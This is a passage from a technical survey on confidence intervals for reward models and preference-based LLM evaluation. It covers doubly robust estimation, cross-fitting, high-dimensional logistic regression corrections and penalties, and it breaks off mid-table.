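The plug-in estimate averages $\hat g$ over answers from $\pi$. Its bias is the network's average error. Early stopping and weight penalties pull the network's predictions away from the data, so this error usually shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. A standard error computed from the spread of the predictions does not include this bias.

The old comparisons can correct the bias. In each of them, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $Z=1$ if the judge preferred $Y_1$. The residual $Z-\hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)$ equals the network's error on average, but at the answers that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ tends to give. Multiplying it by the weight $w(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ shifts the average to the answers that $\pi$ tends to give. With $\hat w$ for the estimated weight, each comparison gets the score

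$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y_2)\big] + \hat w(X,Y_1)\,\big[Z-\hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)\big],$$

and the estimate of $\theta$ is the average score.

To find its bias, treat $\hat g$ and $\hat w$ as fixed functions. The first term is off by $\mathbb{E}[w(\hat g-g)]$, and the second has mean $\mathbb{E}[\hat w(g-\hat g)]$. Adding them gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi]-\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[(w-\hat w)(\hat g-g)\big].$$

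The bias is zero if either function is correct, a property called double robustness. The score is also orthogonal, meaning that a small error in $\hat g$ alone or in $\hat w$ alone leaves its mean unchanged. When both functions are wrong, the bias is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors. For a confidence interval to be valid, this product must shrink faster than the standard error, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so it is enough for each error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

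Suppose $\hat g$ is off by 5 percentage points and $\hat w$ by 0.1, and the two policies are similar enough that the weights stay near 1. The plug-in estimate could then be off by about 0.05, while the corrected estimate is off by at most 0.005. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error is also about 0.005, so the correction reduces the worst-case bias from about ten standard errors to about one. A bias of one standard error still lowers coverage to about 83%, as in the frozen-feature example.

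An average reward difference is harder to estimate than a win rate, because a reward difference is the log odds of $g$, which is a curved function of $g$. Correcting the average of a curved function leaves an additional bias proportional to the squared error of $\hat g$, even if the weights are exact. For this bias to be negligible, the network's error must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

### Sample splitting

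The calculation treated $\hat g$ as fixed, which fails if the network trained on the same comparisons that supply the residuals. A large enough network can reproduce every label it has seen. All residuals are then zero, and the corrected estimate collapses back to the plug-in estimate. Cross-fitting prevents this while still using all the data:

1. Split the comparisons at random into, say, five parts.
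2. Train $\hat g$, and $\hat w$ if it is unknown, on four parts.
3. Compute $\psi$ for every comparison in the fifth part.
4. Repeat with each part in turn, and average all $n$ scores.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt n$ to get the standard error, and form the Wald interval.

The price is five training runs instead of one.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to rankings of language models. In the paper's simulations, the true preferences depend on five covariates. The paper computes coverage over 100 runs for three scores: the average win rate, a Bradley-Terry score, and rank centrality, which is the share of time a random walk towards preferred models spends at each model. The intended coverage is 95%.

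| Target | Estimate | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | plug-in | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average win rate | corrected | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Bradley-Terry score | plug-in | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Bradley-Terry score | corrected | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Rank centrality | plug-in | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Rank centrality | corrected | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

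Plug-in coverage does not improve with more data. The corrected intervals have good coverage for win rates and worse coverage for Bradley-Terry scores, which average log odds and so have the additional squared-error bias. On 32,980 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, the two methods give similar scores, but the plug-in intervals shrink to almost zero width.

The learned functions in this study are boosted decision trees, not neural networks, so the table is stronger evidence for the correction than for deep learning. The method can still use a reward model, because Frauen and colleagues allow an existing automatic judge's predictions as an additional input to $\hat g$ and assume nothing about their quality. A good judge lowered the error in the simulations, and in theory a bad one reduces precision without making the interval invalid.

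### What the theorems assume about the network

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, gave some of the first proofs that this kind of inference works with modern deep networks. Their main target is the average effect of a treatment, and their application is a retailer's catalogue mailing to about 300,000 consumers. One network predicts spending and plays the part of $\hat g$. A second predicts who receives a catalogue and plays the part of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They prove that the squared error of such a network is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

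$$n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\beta$ the number of bounded derivatives of the true function. The root-mean-square error then beats $n^{-1/4}$ if $\beta>d$, and their theorem on asymptotic normality assumes this for both functions. Their data have 150 covariates. If all of them counted as continuous, the true functions would need more than 150 derivatives.

Farrell and colleagues avoid sample splitting because deep networks need a lot of data, and control overfitting by limiting the size of the network instead. Under their conditions, the number of weights grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Reward models have hundreds or thousands of weights per comparison, so this proof does not cover them.

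Yan, Chen and Yao (2025), in *Semiparametric M-estimation with overparameterized neural networks*, do allow far more weights than observations. Their target is a short vector of coefficients in a model that also contains an unknown function. In preference data, one such coefficient might be the effect of an additional hundred words on the log odds that a judge picks an answer, while a network accounts for everything else. They fit the coefficients and the network together and prove that the coefficients have a normal limit with the usual $1/\sqrt n$ error, under conditions that include the following:

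- Training penalizes the squared distance of the weights from their random starting values. It follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- The network is so wide that its training nearly coincides with kernel regression, a method with fixed features.
- The unknown function has more than $d/2$ derivatives, and so does the function that separates the coefficients from the nuisance.
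- In the regression example, the variables of interest still vary when the network's inputs stay the same.

The width condition is extreme. For general losses, the required width grows exponentially with training time, and if the loss is merely convex, training time must grow at least like $n^2$. The exponential factor disappears for squared-error loss, but reward models use the logistic loss. The condition on variation would also rule out the answer-length example if the network reads the full text, because the text determines its length. More fundamentally, the theorem allows a huge number of weights because the features hardly move during training, so it is close to the frozen-feature theory even though the whole network trains.

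### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, bring the corrected win rate to preference data. They use each comparison twice, once in each order, which lowers the variance. They assume that the weights $w$ and their estimates are bounded, and that $\hat g$ and $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ come from outside data or from cross-fitting. With $\rho=\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1$ for the relative error in the reference policy, the mean squared error of their estimate is

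$$\frac{V}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{\|\hat g-g\|}{n}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\|\rho\|}{n}\right) + O\big(\|\rho\|^2\,\|\hat g-g\|^2\big),$$

where $V/n$ is the smallest variance that any regular estimator can reach in large samples.

A developer who generated the answers and stored their probabilities knows $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ exactly, so $\rho=0$ and the last term vanishes, however slowly the network learns. Errors in $\hat g$ widen the interval but do not bias the estimate. The classical guarantee therefore holds for win rates with known sampling probabilities and a network of any size, provided that cross-fitting keeps training and evaluation data separate and the policy $\pi$ does not depend on the comparisons used to evaluate it.

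In practice, the assumption most likely to fail is that the weights are bounded. The probability of an answer is a product over its word fragments. If $\pi$ gives each of 200 fragments a probability only 5% higher than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, and a few comparisons dominate the average. Xu and colleagues clip large weights when they train a policy with their method. In an estimate of the win rate, clipping makes $\hat w$ differ from $w$ even when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is known, so the estimate again depends on the accuracy of the network.

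They test double robustness on generated film reviews, where an automatic sentiment classifier supplies the preferences and the tuned policy's true win rate is 0.681. They make $\hat g$ wrong by replacing it with random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ wrong by using the language model from before fine-tuning. The experiment measures error over 500 repetitions but does not measure coverage. If both estimates are wrong, the error stays large and hardly falls beyond 800 comparisons. It falls substantially if either one is right, and it is close to zero at 1,500 comparisons if both are right.

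The training method, doubly robust preference optimization, maximizes the corrected win rate minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one contains the reward error only multiplied by $\|\rho\|$. The corresponding bound for proximal policy optimization, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, contains the reward error itself. Both bounds also contain $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ measures the complexity of the set of policies, so they guarantee little for a language model with billions of weights.

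The method won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of direct preference optimization on summaries of Reddit posts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the version with a Bradley-Terry reward won 57% of comparisons against proximal policy optimization and roughly tied with direct preference optimization. These win rates measure the quality of the tuned models and provide no evidence about intervals.

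### Variance-reduced preference optimization

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, apply a similar correction to the training loss of the reward model. They assume that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is known or very accurately specified, and they first train a second, more flexible preference model. Let $\ell$ be the usual loss on a labeled comparison and $\bar\ell$ the loss averaged over the labels that the second model predicts. The new loss is

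$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\bar\ell_i(\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell(\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the reward model's parameters and the last term averages over new pairs of answers from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The two terms with $\bar\ell$ cancel on average, so they do not change the target. They remove noise that comes from which answers happened to be in the dataset.

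Averaging over all possible pairs of answers helps only if the reward model is misspecified. If the model is correct, the expected gradient at the true parameter is zero for every pair, so the choice of pairs adds no noise for averaging to remove. If the model is misspecified, the best-fitting parameter (the pseudo-true value) depends on which pairs the data contain, and averaging makes the estimate more stable. Averaging also has no benefit if the reference policy always gives the same answer.

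Ye and colleagues prove that the variance falls by an amount of order $1/n$, plus a remainder of order $d^{3/2}/n^{3/2}$, where $d$ is now the number of reward parameters. The bound guarantees a negligible remainder only if $n$ is much larger than $d^3$. For a linear head with 2,048 weights, that means far more than 8.6 billion comparisons. On Anthropic's dialogue data, judges preferred the tuned model's responses to the baselines' 77–81% of the time. The method may therefore work well at sample sizes too small for its theorem to guarantee much.

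### How fast networks learn rewards

How fast the networks learn still matters when a developer does not know the sampling probabilities, for instance because several outside models wrote the answers. It also matters for average rewards. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) constructs intervals for the average difference in score between two language models on a chosen kind of prompt, such as medical questions. Because two models may never have been compared directly, the paper combines residuals from all compared pairs, with weights from a random walk that favours pairs with high Fisher information. Its estimate reaches the lowest possible asymptotic variance if the networks learn the score functions fast enough.

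For reward models, the bound by Sun and colleagues gives one estimate of that speed. With margin exponent $\alpha=0$, it limits the squared error of the preference probabilities at the same rate as the bound by Farrell and colleagues, $n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)}$. For smoothness $\beta=2$ and embedding dimension $d=2{,}048$, the exponent is $-2/2050$, so a million comparisons give a factor of 0.99. Reducing the factor to one half would take $2^{1025}$ comparisons. At $d=10$, the exponent is $-1/6$ and a million comparisons give a factor of 0.1. The required root-mean-square error below $n^{-1/4}$ corresponds to a squared error below $n^{-1/2}$, or 0.001 for a million comparisons, which the bound does not guarantee even at $d=10$.

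Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the squared error of the reward itself by a multiple of $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$. The exponent never reaches $-1/2$, so their bound cannot establish the required speed, however smooth the reward is. The table gives the rates for $\beta=2$ and a million comparisons. It includes the best rate that any method can guarantee for all functions of a given smoothness. Farrell and colleagues show that a specially designed network attains this rate up to logarithmic factors.

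| Bound on squared error | Factor at $d=2{,}048$ | Factor at $d=10$ | Fast enough if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, $\alpha=0$ | 0.99 | 0.10 | $\beta>d$ |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.14 | never |
| Best possible, $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ | 0.97 | 0.02 | $\beta>d/2$ |

A better proof would not fix the argument, because smoothness alone is too weak an assumption in 2,048 dimensions. Liu, Shi and Sun list embeddings with up to 12,288 dimensions.

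Luo and colleagues also assume a fixed set of answers that are well connected by comparisons, whereas real datasets rarely contain the same answer twice. They do show that when the best answer usually wins by a wide margin, a reward model can pick it despite considerable error in the scores. Clear preferences therefore improve decisions, but they don't make the scores more accurate, as an interval for an average reward requires.

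The optimistic case depends on low intrinsic dimension. An embedding may have 2,048 coordinates while the reward varies along only a few directions, or while the embeddings of real answers lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Yan and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can adapt to such structure, so that the smaller dimension replaces $d$ in the rate. This differs from the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning, which counts directions in the space of weights. But with $\beta=2$, the best possible rate is fast enough only for three dimensions or fewer. A ten-dimensional reward function would need more than five derivatives. Luo and colleagues assume a low dimension in their simulations, which use ten inputs.

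*Inference-time Alignment with Rewards in Besov Spaces* (2026) allows the reward to be smooth in some regions and change sharply in others, which is more realistic than assuming uniform smoothness. It proves that networks outperform linear estimators on such rewards because they learn their features. It also proves that alternating between generating answers and refitting the reward improves the final choice of answers, especially if the true reward has local structure. These results support the hope that networks learn faster than the worst-case rates suggest. They also show a gap in the theory of statistical inference, because the theorem of Yan and colleagues covers huge networks only where their features stay nearly fixed. The Besov results concern regret, the loss from choosing worse answers than the best available, and they use scored examples instead of comparisons.

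A fast convergence rate would still not give a confidence interval. A risk bound provides no limiting distribution, and it limits only the average error over many answers, so the error for a particular answer can be much larger. The bound also depends on an unknown smoothness and on constants that nobody has computed. With $d=10$ and a million comparisons, the bound of Sun and colleagues on the typical error in a preference probability is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32 percentage points, times an unknown constant.

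## The view that the formulas need correcting for high dimension

Statisticians in the third group return to the linear head, where they can calculate the constants that the bounds for deep networks leave unspecified. They keep the frozen features, the Bradley-Terry model and the likelihood. Their only change is to let the number of parameters $p$, previously assumed fixed, grow with the number of comparisons $n$ so that the ratio $\kappa = p/n$ converges to a positive constant.

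Although no developer adds features to a reward model as comparisons come in, the new limit lets the number of features $p$ grow with the number of comparisons to approximate one particular fit, say with 2,000 features and 20,000 comparisons. The classical limit approximates that fit by one where the ratio of features to comparisons is zero, while the new limit uses the actual ratio of 0.1.

### How fast the number of parameters may grow

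Before this theory existed, statisticians asked how quickly $p$ could grow without invalidating the classical results. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) cites two sufficient conditions. The normal approximation for the estimate holds if $p^2/n \to 0$, and the chi-square approximation for the likelihood-ratio test holds under the weaker condition $p^{3/2}/n \to 0$. The test statistic is twice the gap between the highest log-likelihood overall and the highest under the hypothesis being tested. By Wilks's theorem, this statistic has approximately a chi-square distribution if the hypothesis is true, with one degree of freedom for each parameter the hypothesis fixes.

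A rough calculation reproduces both powers of $p$. Suppose that fitting $p$ parameters causes a relative error of order $p/n$. An estimate of a quantity of order 1 then has a bias of order $p/n$ and a standard error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The bias is negligible if their ratio, $p/\sqrt n$, is small, or equivalently if $p^2/n$ is small. For a test of all $p$ parameters at once, the chi-square distribution has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2p}$. A relative error of order $p/n$ shifts the mean by order $p^2/n$, which is of order $p^{3/2}/n$ standard deviations.

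Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, show that the second condition is sharp for normally distributed features and a true parameter of zero. In that case, the chi-square approximation for the test of all parameters holds if and only if $p^{3/2}/n \to 0$. They also construct a confidence set that doesn't rely on a limit. It contains every $w$ whose log-likelihood is within $p\log(en/p) + \log(1/\delta)$ of the maximum, and it covers the true $w$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any features, provided the logistic model is correct and the choices are independent. This set is much wider than the one from the chi-square approximation. With 2,048 features and 33,845 comparisons, the 95% set allows a log-likelihood gap of about 7,800, compared with 1,080 under the chi-square approximation. If the likelihood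 is roughly quadratic, the interval for a single reward difference extends about 125 standard errors to each side.

### The theory for a fixed ratio

Sur and Candès assume that the feature differences $z$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with uncorrelated features, and that choices follow the logistic model exactly. They hold fixed the signal variance $v$, which is the variance of the true reward difference $w^{*\top}z$ across comparisons. At $v = 5$, a typical reward difference is 2.2, and about 95% of the preference probabilities lie between 1% and 99%. Their model has no intercept and its features have mean zero, which fits comparisons well because shuffling the order of the two answers makes the distribution of $z$ symmetric around zero.

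In the limit, the estimated reward difference for a new pair with true difference $m$ behaves like

$$\hat w^\top z \;\approx\; a\,m + \sqrt{\kappa}\,s\,G, \qquad G \sim N(0,1).$$

The inflation factor $a$ exceeds 1, so a fit exaggerates every reward difference by the same proportion on average. The number $s$ is the standard deviation of one estimated coefficient when each feature has variance $1/n$. Together with a third unknown $\lambda$, these two numbers are the only solution of

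$$\begin{aligned}
s^2 &= \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[2\sigma(Q_1)\,\big(\lambda\,\sigma(\mathrm{prox}_\lambda(Q_2))\big)^2\Big],\\
0 &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(Q_1)\,Q_1\,\lambda\,\sigma(\mathrm{prox}_\lambda(Q_2))\Big],\\
1-\kappa &= \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2\sigma(Q_1)}{1+\lambda\,\sigma'(\mathrm{prox}_\lambda(Q_2))}\right],
\end{aligned}$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are jointly normal with mean zero, variances $v$ and $a^2v+\kappa s^2$, and covariance $-av$, and

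$$\mathrm{prox}_\lambda(q) = \arg\min_t \Big\{\lambda\log(1+e^t) + \tfrac12(t-q)^2\Big\}.$$

For a single comparison, $Q_1$ is the log odds, under the true reward, of the choice the judge made, and $Q_2$ is the log odds of the opposite choice according to a model fitted without this comparison. Adding the comparison to the data shifts that prediction from $Q_2$ to $\mathrm{prox}_\lambda(Q_2)$, and $\lambda$ determines the size of the shift. The first equation calculates the noise in the estimate from the squared shifts of single comparisons. The second is the score equation in the direction of the true reward, and it makes the residuals uncorrelated with the true log odds. The third sets the average influence of a comparison on its own prediction equal to the number of parameters per comparison.

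In the classical limit, that influence is zero and $a=1$. When the ratio is positive, each judge's choice shifts the fit towards that choice. The model then fits the observed choices better than the true reward does, by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

### Results at signal variance 5

Sur and Candès simulate 4,000 observations and 800 features, a ratio of 0.2. That is five observations per feature, and common rules of thumb treat five or ten as enough. The theory gives $a = 1.499$, and the simulated coefficients scatter around a line with that slope. A true reward difference of 2, or an 88% preference, is therefore estimated as about 3, or 95%.

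In a companion simulation with the same ratio and signal variance, half of the coefficients are zero. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates of these zero coefficients have a standard deviation of about 4.75, close to the 4.744 given by the high-dimensional theory, whereas the classical inverse Fisher information gives 2.66. A likelihood-ratio test of a single true null hypothesis rejects it 10.77% of the time at the 5% level. At the 0.01% level, the test rejects it 0.136% of the time, almost fourteen times too often.

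The test statistic still follows a chi-square distribution, but scaled by $\kappa s^2/\lambda$. When the ratio of features to observations is 0.1, the inflation factor is 1.168 and the chi-square multiplier is 1.166. Dividing the statistic by this multiplier corrects the test. With 8,000 observations and 800 features, the corrected 5% test rejects in 5.01% of 500,000 repetitions.

An earlier paper, *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur, Chen and Candès, 2017), shows that the usual small-sample correction cannot replace the high-dimensional one. It studies the case with no signal, where the multiplier is about 1.5 at a ratio of 0.3. The small-sample method, called the Bartlett correction, rescales the likelihood-ratio statistic to have the right mean when $p$ is fixed and small. Correct p-values are uniformly distributed, so a goodness-of-fit statistic for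 uniformity should be near 19. It is 5,599 after the Bartlett correction and 16 after the high-dimensional one.

The published constants also determine how often an ordinary Wald interval contains the true reward difference of a new pair. Statistical software computes the standard error from the curvature at the estimate. For a new pair, the square of this standard error tends to $\lambda$, while the true variance is $\kappa s^2$, so the chi-square multiplier is also the true variance divided by the estimated one. At $\kappa = 0.2$ the simulated rejection rate implies a multiplier of about 1.48. Nominal 95% intervals then have the following coverage at signal variance 5.

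| | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation factor | 1.168 | 1.499 |
| Standard deviation of the estimated difference | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| Coverage if the true difference is 0 | 93% | 89% |
| Coverage if the true difference is 2.24 | 91% | 84% |
| Coverage if the true difference is 4.47 | 86% | 71% |

The intervals are least reliable for the clearest preferences, because inflation shifts large reward differences the most. Inflation by a common factor changes the predicted preference probabilities but keeps the answers in the same order. In reinforcement learning, it also acts like a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

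### When no estimate exists

As with a single comparison, a linear head that ranks every training pair correctly has no maximum likelihood estimate, because larger weights always make the observed choices more probable.

With enough features, a reward head can match all the judges' choices even if the judges choose at random. Sur and colleagues explain this by counting dimensions. The reward differences that a head can produce for $n$ comparisons form a space of dimension $p$. The vectors whose signs match all the judges' choices form a cone, which behaves as if it had dimension $n/2$. In $n$ dimensions, the space and the cone almost certainly meet if $p + n/2 > n$, or $\kappa = p/n > 1/2$.

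A real signal makes perfect ranking easier, so the boundary falls. Sur and Candès report the exact result from a companion paper. In large samples the estimate exists if

$$\kappa < \min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(G - tU)_+^2\big],$$

where $G$ is standard normal, $U$ is independent of it with density $2\sigma(\sqrt v\,u)\varphi(u)$, $\varphi$ is the normal density, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero. Without a signal, the minimum is at $t=0$ and equals 1/2. The three-equation system has a solution exactly where the estimate exists.

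This boundary also helps estimate the signal variance, which the corrections require but nobody observes. Calculating it from the inflated estimates would overstate it. Sur and Candès instead fit models to smaller and smaller random subsets of the data and note the size at which a perfect ranking becomes possible half of the time. The boundary formula converts that size into a signal variance. In 6,000 trials with a true $\sqrt v$ of 2.236, the method gives 2.277 on average, and a chi-square multiplier of 1.168 compared with the true value of 1.166.

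If the ratio of features to comparisons is limited to 1/2, a head with 2,048 features can almost never be estimated from 4,096 comparisons or fewer. A head with the 8,192 features of LLaMA 70B needs more than 16,384 comparisons. Both requirements are higher when judges are consistent.

### Correlated features and corrected intervals

The features in a hidden state are correlated, so one might hope that 2,048 of them count as fewer. For an unpenalized fit they do not. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, prove this in a few lines. Let $\Sigma = LL^\top$ be the covariance matrix of $z$. The likelihood depends on $w$ only through the reward differences, and

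$$w^\top z = (L^\top w)^\top (L^{-1}z).$$

The features in $L^{-1}z$ are uncorrelated, and fitting the head to them gives the same rewards as fitting it to $z$. Inflation, noise and the existence of the estimate therefore depend only on $\kappa$ and $v$. A direction in which the features hardly vary uses up as many degrees of freedom as the most important one. Correlation does affect individual coefficients, because a coefficient has a larger error when the other features nearly determine its feature.

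For the reward difference between two answers, their theorem gives the interval

$$\frac{1}{a}\left(\hat w^\top z \;\pm\; 1.96\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}{n}}\right),$$

provided that the true difference is not very large relative to its standard error. In simulations with a ratio of 0.2 and signal variance 5, corrected 95% intervals for a coefficient contain the truth 94.99% of the time. If the method has to estimate the signal variance and the covariances from the data, coverage is 94.80%.

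The corrected interval is often narrower than the one software prints. At a ratio of 0.2, its half-width for a typical new pair is about 2.8, compared with 3.4 for the printed interval. Inflated rewards make comparisons look more lopsided, and therefore less informative, than they are, so the software reports a larger standard error than a fit without inflation would have. The printed interval is still too narrow for the inflated estimate, although it is too wide for a correctly centred one.

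### The count for reward models

The growth conditions are easy to check for frozen features. The table compares the simulation by Liu and colleagues, their PRISM application, and a linear head on the 26 million curated pairs of *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Fit | Parameters | Comparisons | $p/n$ | $p^2/n$ | $p^{3/2}/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, largest sample | 5 | 600 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
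| PRISM, reward parameters only | 2,048 | 33,845 | 0.06 | 124 | 2.7 |
| 26 million pairs | 2,048 | 26,000,000 | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| 26 million pairs, LLaMA 70B features | 8,192 | 26,000,000 | 0.0003 | 2.6 | 0.03 |

The simulation falls in the classical regime, but $p^2/n$ is about 3,000 times larger in the application, which falls outside it. Good coverage with three reward features is therefore weak evidence for coverage with 2,048. The classical conditions look far more plausible with 26 million comparisons, although $p^2/n$ still exceeds 1 for the largest hidden states.

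These conditions are limits without constants, so a value of 124 does not show how wrong the intervals are. The published solutions give a better estimate. Sur and Candès find numerically that inflation and excess variance both increase with the ratio and with the signal variance. If the signal variance in PRISM is at most 5, the inflation factor at a ratio of 0.06 lies between 1 and 1.168. It is probably below 1.10, the value from linear interpolation, because the known values at ratios of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 rise at an increasing rate. A nominal 5% test of a true null hypothesis would reject at most about 7% of the time.

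Under these assumptions, dimension lowers coverage by a few percentage points for most pairs, which is a smaller problem than the missing covariance term in the published interval. With the 8,192 features of LLaMA 70B, however, the same comparisons would give a ratio of 0.24, and inflation would exceed 1.5 at signal variance 5.

### Penalties

A ridge penalty adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the average loss. It breaks the invariance that Zhao and colleagues use, because changing the coordinates of $w$ changes its length. Directions with little information now count for less. If the information matrix has eigenvalues $d_1, \dots, d_p$, the effective degrees of freedom are

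$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{d_j}{d_j+\mu}.$$

Suppose there are 2,048 eigenvalues, the $j$-th equal to $1/j$, and the penalty is 0.01. The sum is then about 306, which would lower the ratio for the PRISM data from 0.06 to 0.009.

The fit is biased, however, because to first order it keeps only a share $d_j/(d_j+\mu)$ of the true reward in direction $j$. In this example that share is 99% in the first direction, 50% in the hundredth and 5% in the last. The bias is small if the true reward lies mostly in the leading directions, but when two answers differ in one of the weak directions, the fitted difference in reward is only a fraction of the true difference. An interval built from the variance alone does not account for this bias.

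Developers often apply this penalty as a Gaussian prior. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes a common approach that puts a Gaussian prior on a linear head and approximates the posterior with a normal distribution. The logarithm of a Gaussian prior is a ridge penalty up to a constant, so these posterior intervals have the same bias if the prior is wrong.

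Sterzinger (2026), in *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*, analyses a different penalty in the fixed-ratio limit. It replaces each label $Y$ by

$$\tilde Y = bY + (1-b)\,q,$$

where $q$ is the probability according to a prior model and $0<b<1$. If the prior model is indifferent between all answers, $q$ is one half. Engineers know this as label smoothing, and with $b=0.9$ it turns the labels 1 and 0 into 0.95 and 0.05. An older reward model could also supply $q$. The estimate exists and is unique whenever no feature is a linear combination of the others, and the theory covers ratios up to 1.

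In the limit, the fitted weights equal a combination of the true and the prior weights plus Gaussian noise. Sterzinger derives corrected test statistics from this result, along with a way to estimate the unknown signal variance. The penalty acts only through the rewards, so the covariance matrix drops out here too when the features are normally distributed. Label smoothing guarantees that an estimate exists at ratios where the plain likelihood has none, but unlike ridge, it does not favour strong directions over weak ones. Sterzinger notes that Salehi and colleagues studied general convex penalties in 2019 but gave no results for hypothesis tests.

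### Non-normal features, wrong models and hidden layers

The proofs require normally distributed features, though the conclusions seem to hold more widely. Sur and Candès repeat their simulation with artificial genetic data whose features each take only three values, and find the same inflation of 1.499. Zhao and colleagues use correlated genetic markers at a ratio of 0.29 and get 94.98% coverage. They also fit a logistic regression with 11 variables to subsets of a real dataset of 4,898 wines. At ratios of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, the median coefficient of one acidity measure is 1.21, 1.53 and 1.71 times its value in the full data. The smallest subsets contain only about 42 wines, so this result supports the direction of the effect more than its exact size.

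Text features could violate the assumption in a way that these examples do not test. With 2,048 uncorrelated normal features, the squared length of $z$ varies by only about 3% from one comparison to the next. With text, two nearly identical answers give a very short $z$ and two unrelated answers give a long one. The influence of single comparisons would then vary widely, but the three equations assume the same $\lambda$ for every comparison. A developer can check this by rescaling the stored features to be uncorrelated and measuring how much the length of $z$ varies.

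The theory also assumes that the logistic model is correct and that the reward is linear in the features. Zhao and colleagues leave robustness to a wrong model as an open question. *Debiased Prediction Inference with Non-sparse Loadings in Misspecified High-dimensional Regression Models* (2025) allows the model to be wrong. It starts from a lasso fit, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and corrects for the resulting bias. This gives a Wald interval for the prediction at a new feature vector. The vector's entries may all be nonzero, as they normally are for a difference between hidden states. The guarantee requires sparsity conditions instead of a fixed ratio, and there is no obvious reason why human preferences should depend on only a few coordinates of a hidden state.

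Shen and Bellec take a step towards networks in *Asymptotic normality and confidence intervals for derivatives of 2-layers neural network*. The first layer of their network has random weights, and they train the second with a ridge penalty. The numbers of input variables, hidden units and observations all grow in fixed ratios. They model the response as a linear function of normal inputs plus a random nonlinear part and noise. After an explicit correction, a weighted average of the trained network's derivatives has a normal limit, which they use to construct confidence intervals for the linear coefficients.

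These intervals can lengthen and then shorten as the hidden layer widens, and in many cases they are shortest when the layer is infinitely wide. Valid inference is therefore possible with more weights than observations. But the first layer must be independent of the data, so this is another theory of frozen features, and the loss is squared error instead of the logistic loss. The intervals also apply only to the linear part of the response, because earlier work indicated that random features can learn only that part in this limit. They describe the effect of one input on the response, not the difference between two of the network's outputs.

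## The view that a full network has no classical limit at all

The high-dimensional corrections work only if the features do not depend on the comparisons. A fourth group of researchers holds that no such correction can work when a developer trains every weight, both because the likelihood may have no maximum and because many different weight settings may give the same rewards.

### A maximum that training never reaches

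Like a linear head, a network that ranks every training pair correctly has no maximum likelihood estimate, because larger head weights always raise the likelihood. A full reward model is even more likely to rank every pair correctly, since it has hundreds or thousands of weights per comparison. Opposite labels on the same pair would prevent a perfect ranking, but labelers normally see each pair only once. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that in a public dataset of 77,012 pairs, 2,504 had two answers that became identical because the software cut the text off too early. No network can rank such a pair, but its likelihood is one half for any weights, so the total likelihood still rises with larger head weights if the network ranks all the other pairs correctly.

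The classical standard error then depends on when training stops. Suppose 100 judges all prefer the first of two answers, and training raises the reward difference $\Delta$ until the developer stops it. The formula $1/\sqrt{100\,\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))}$ gives the following intervals from the same data.

| $\Delta$ when training stops | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 2.1 to 3.9 |
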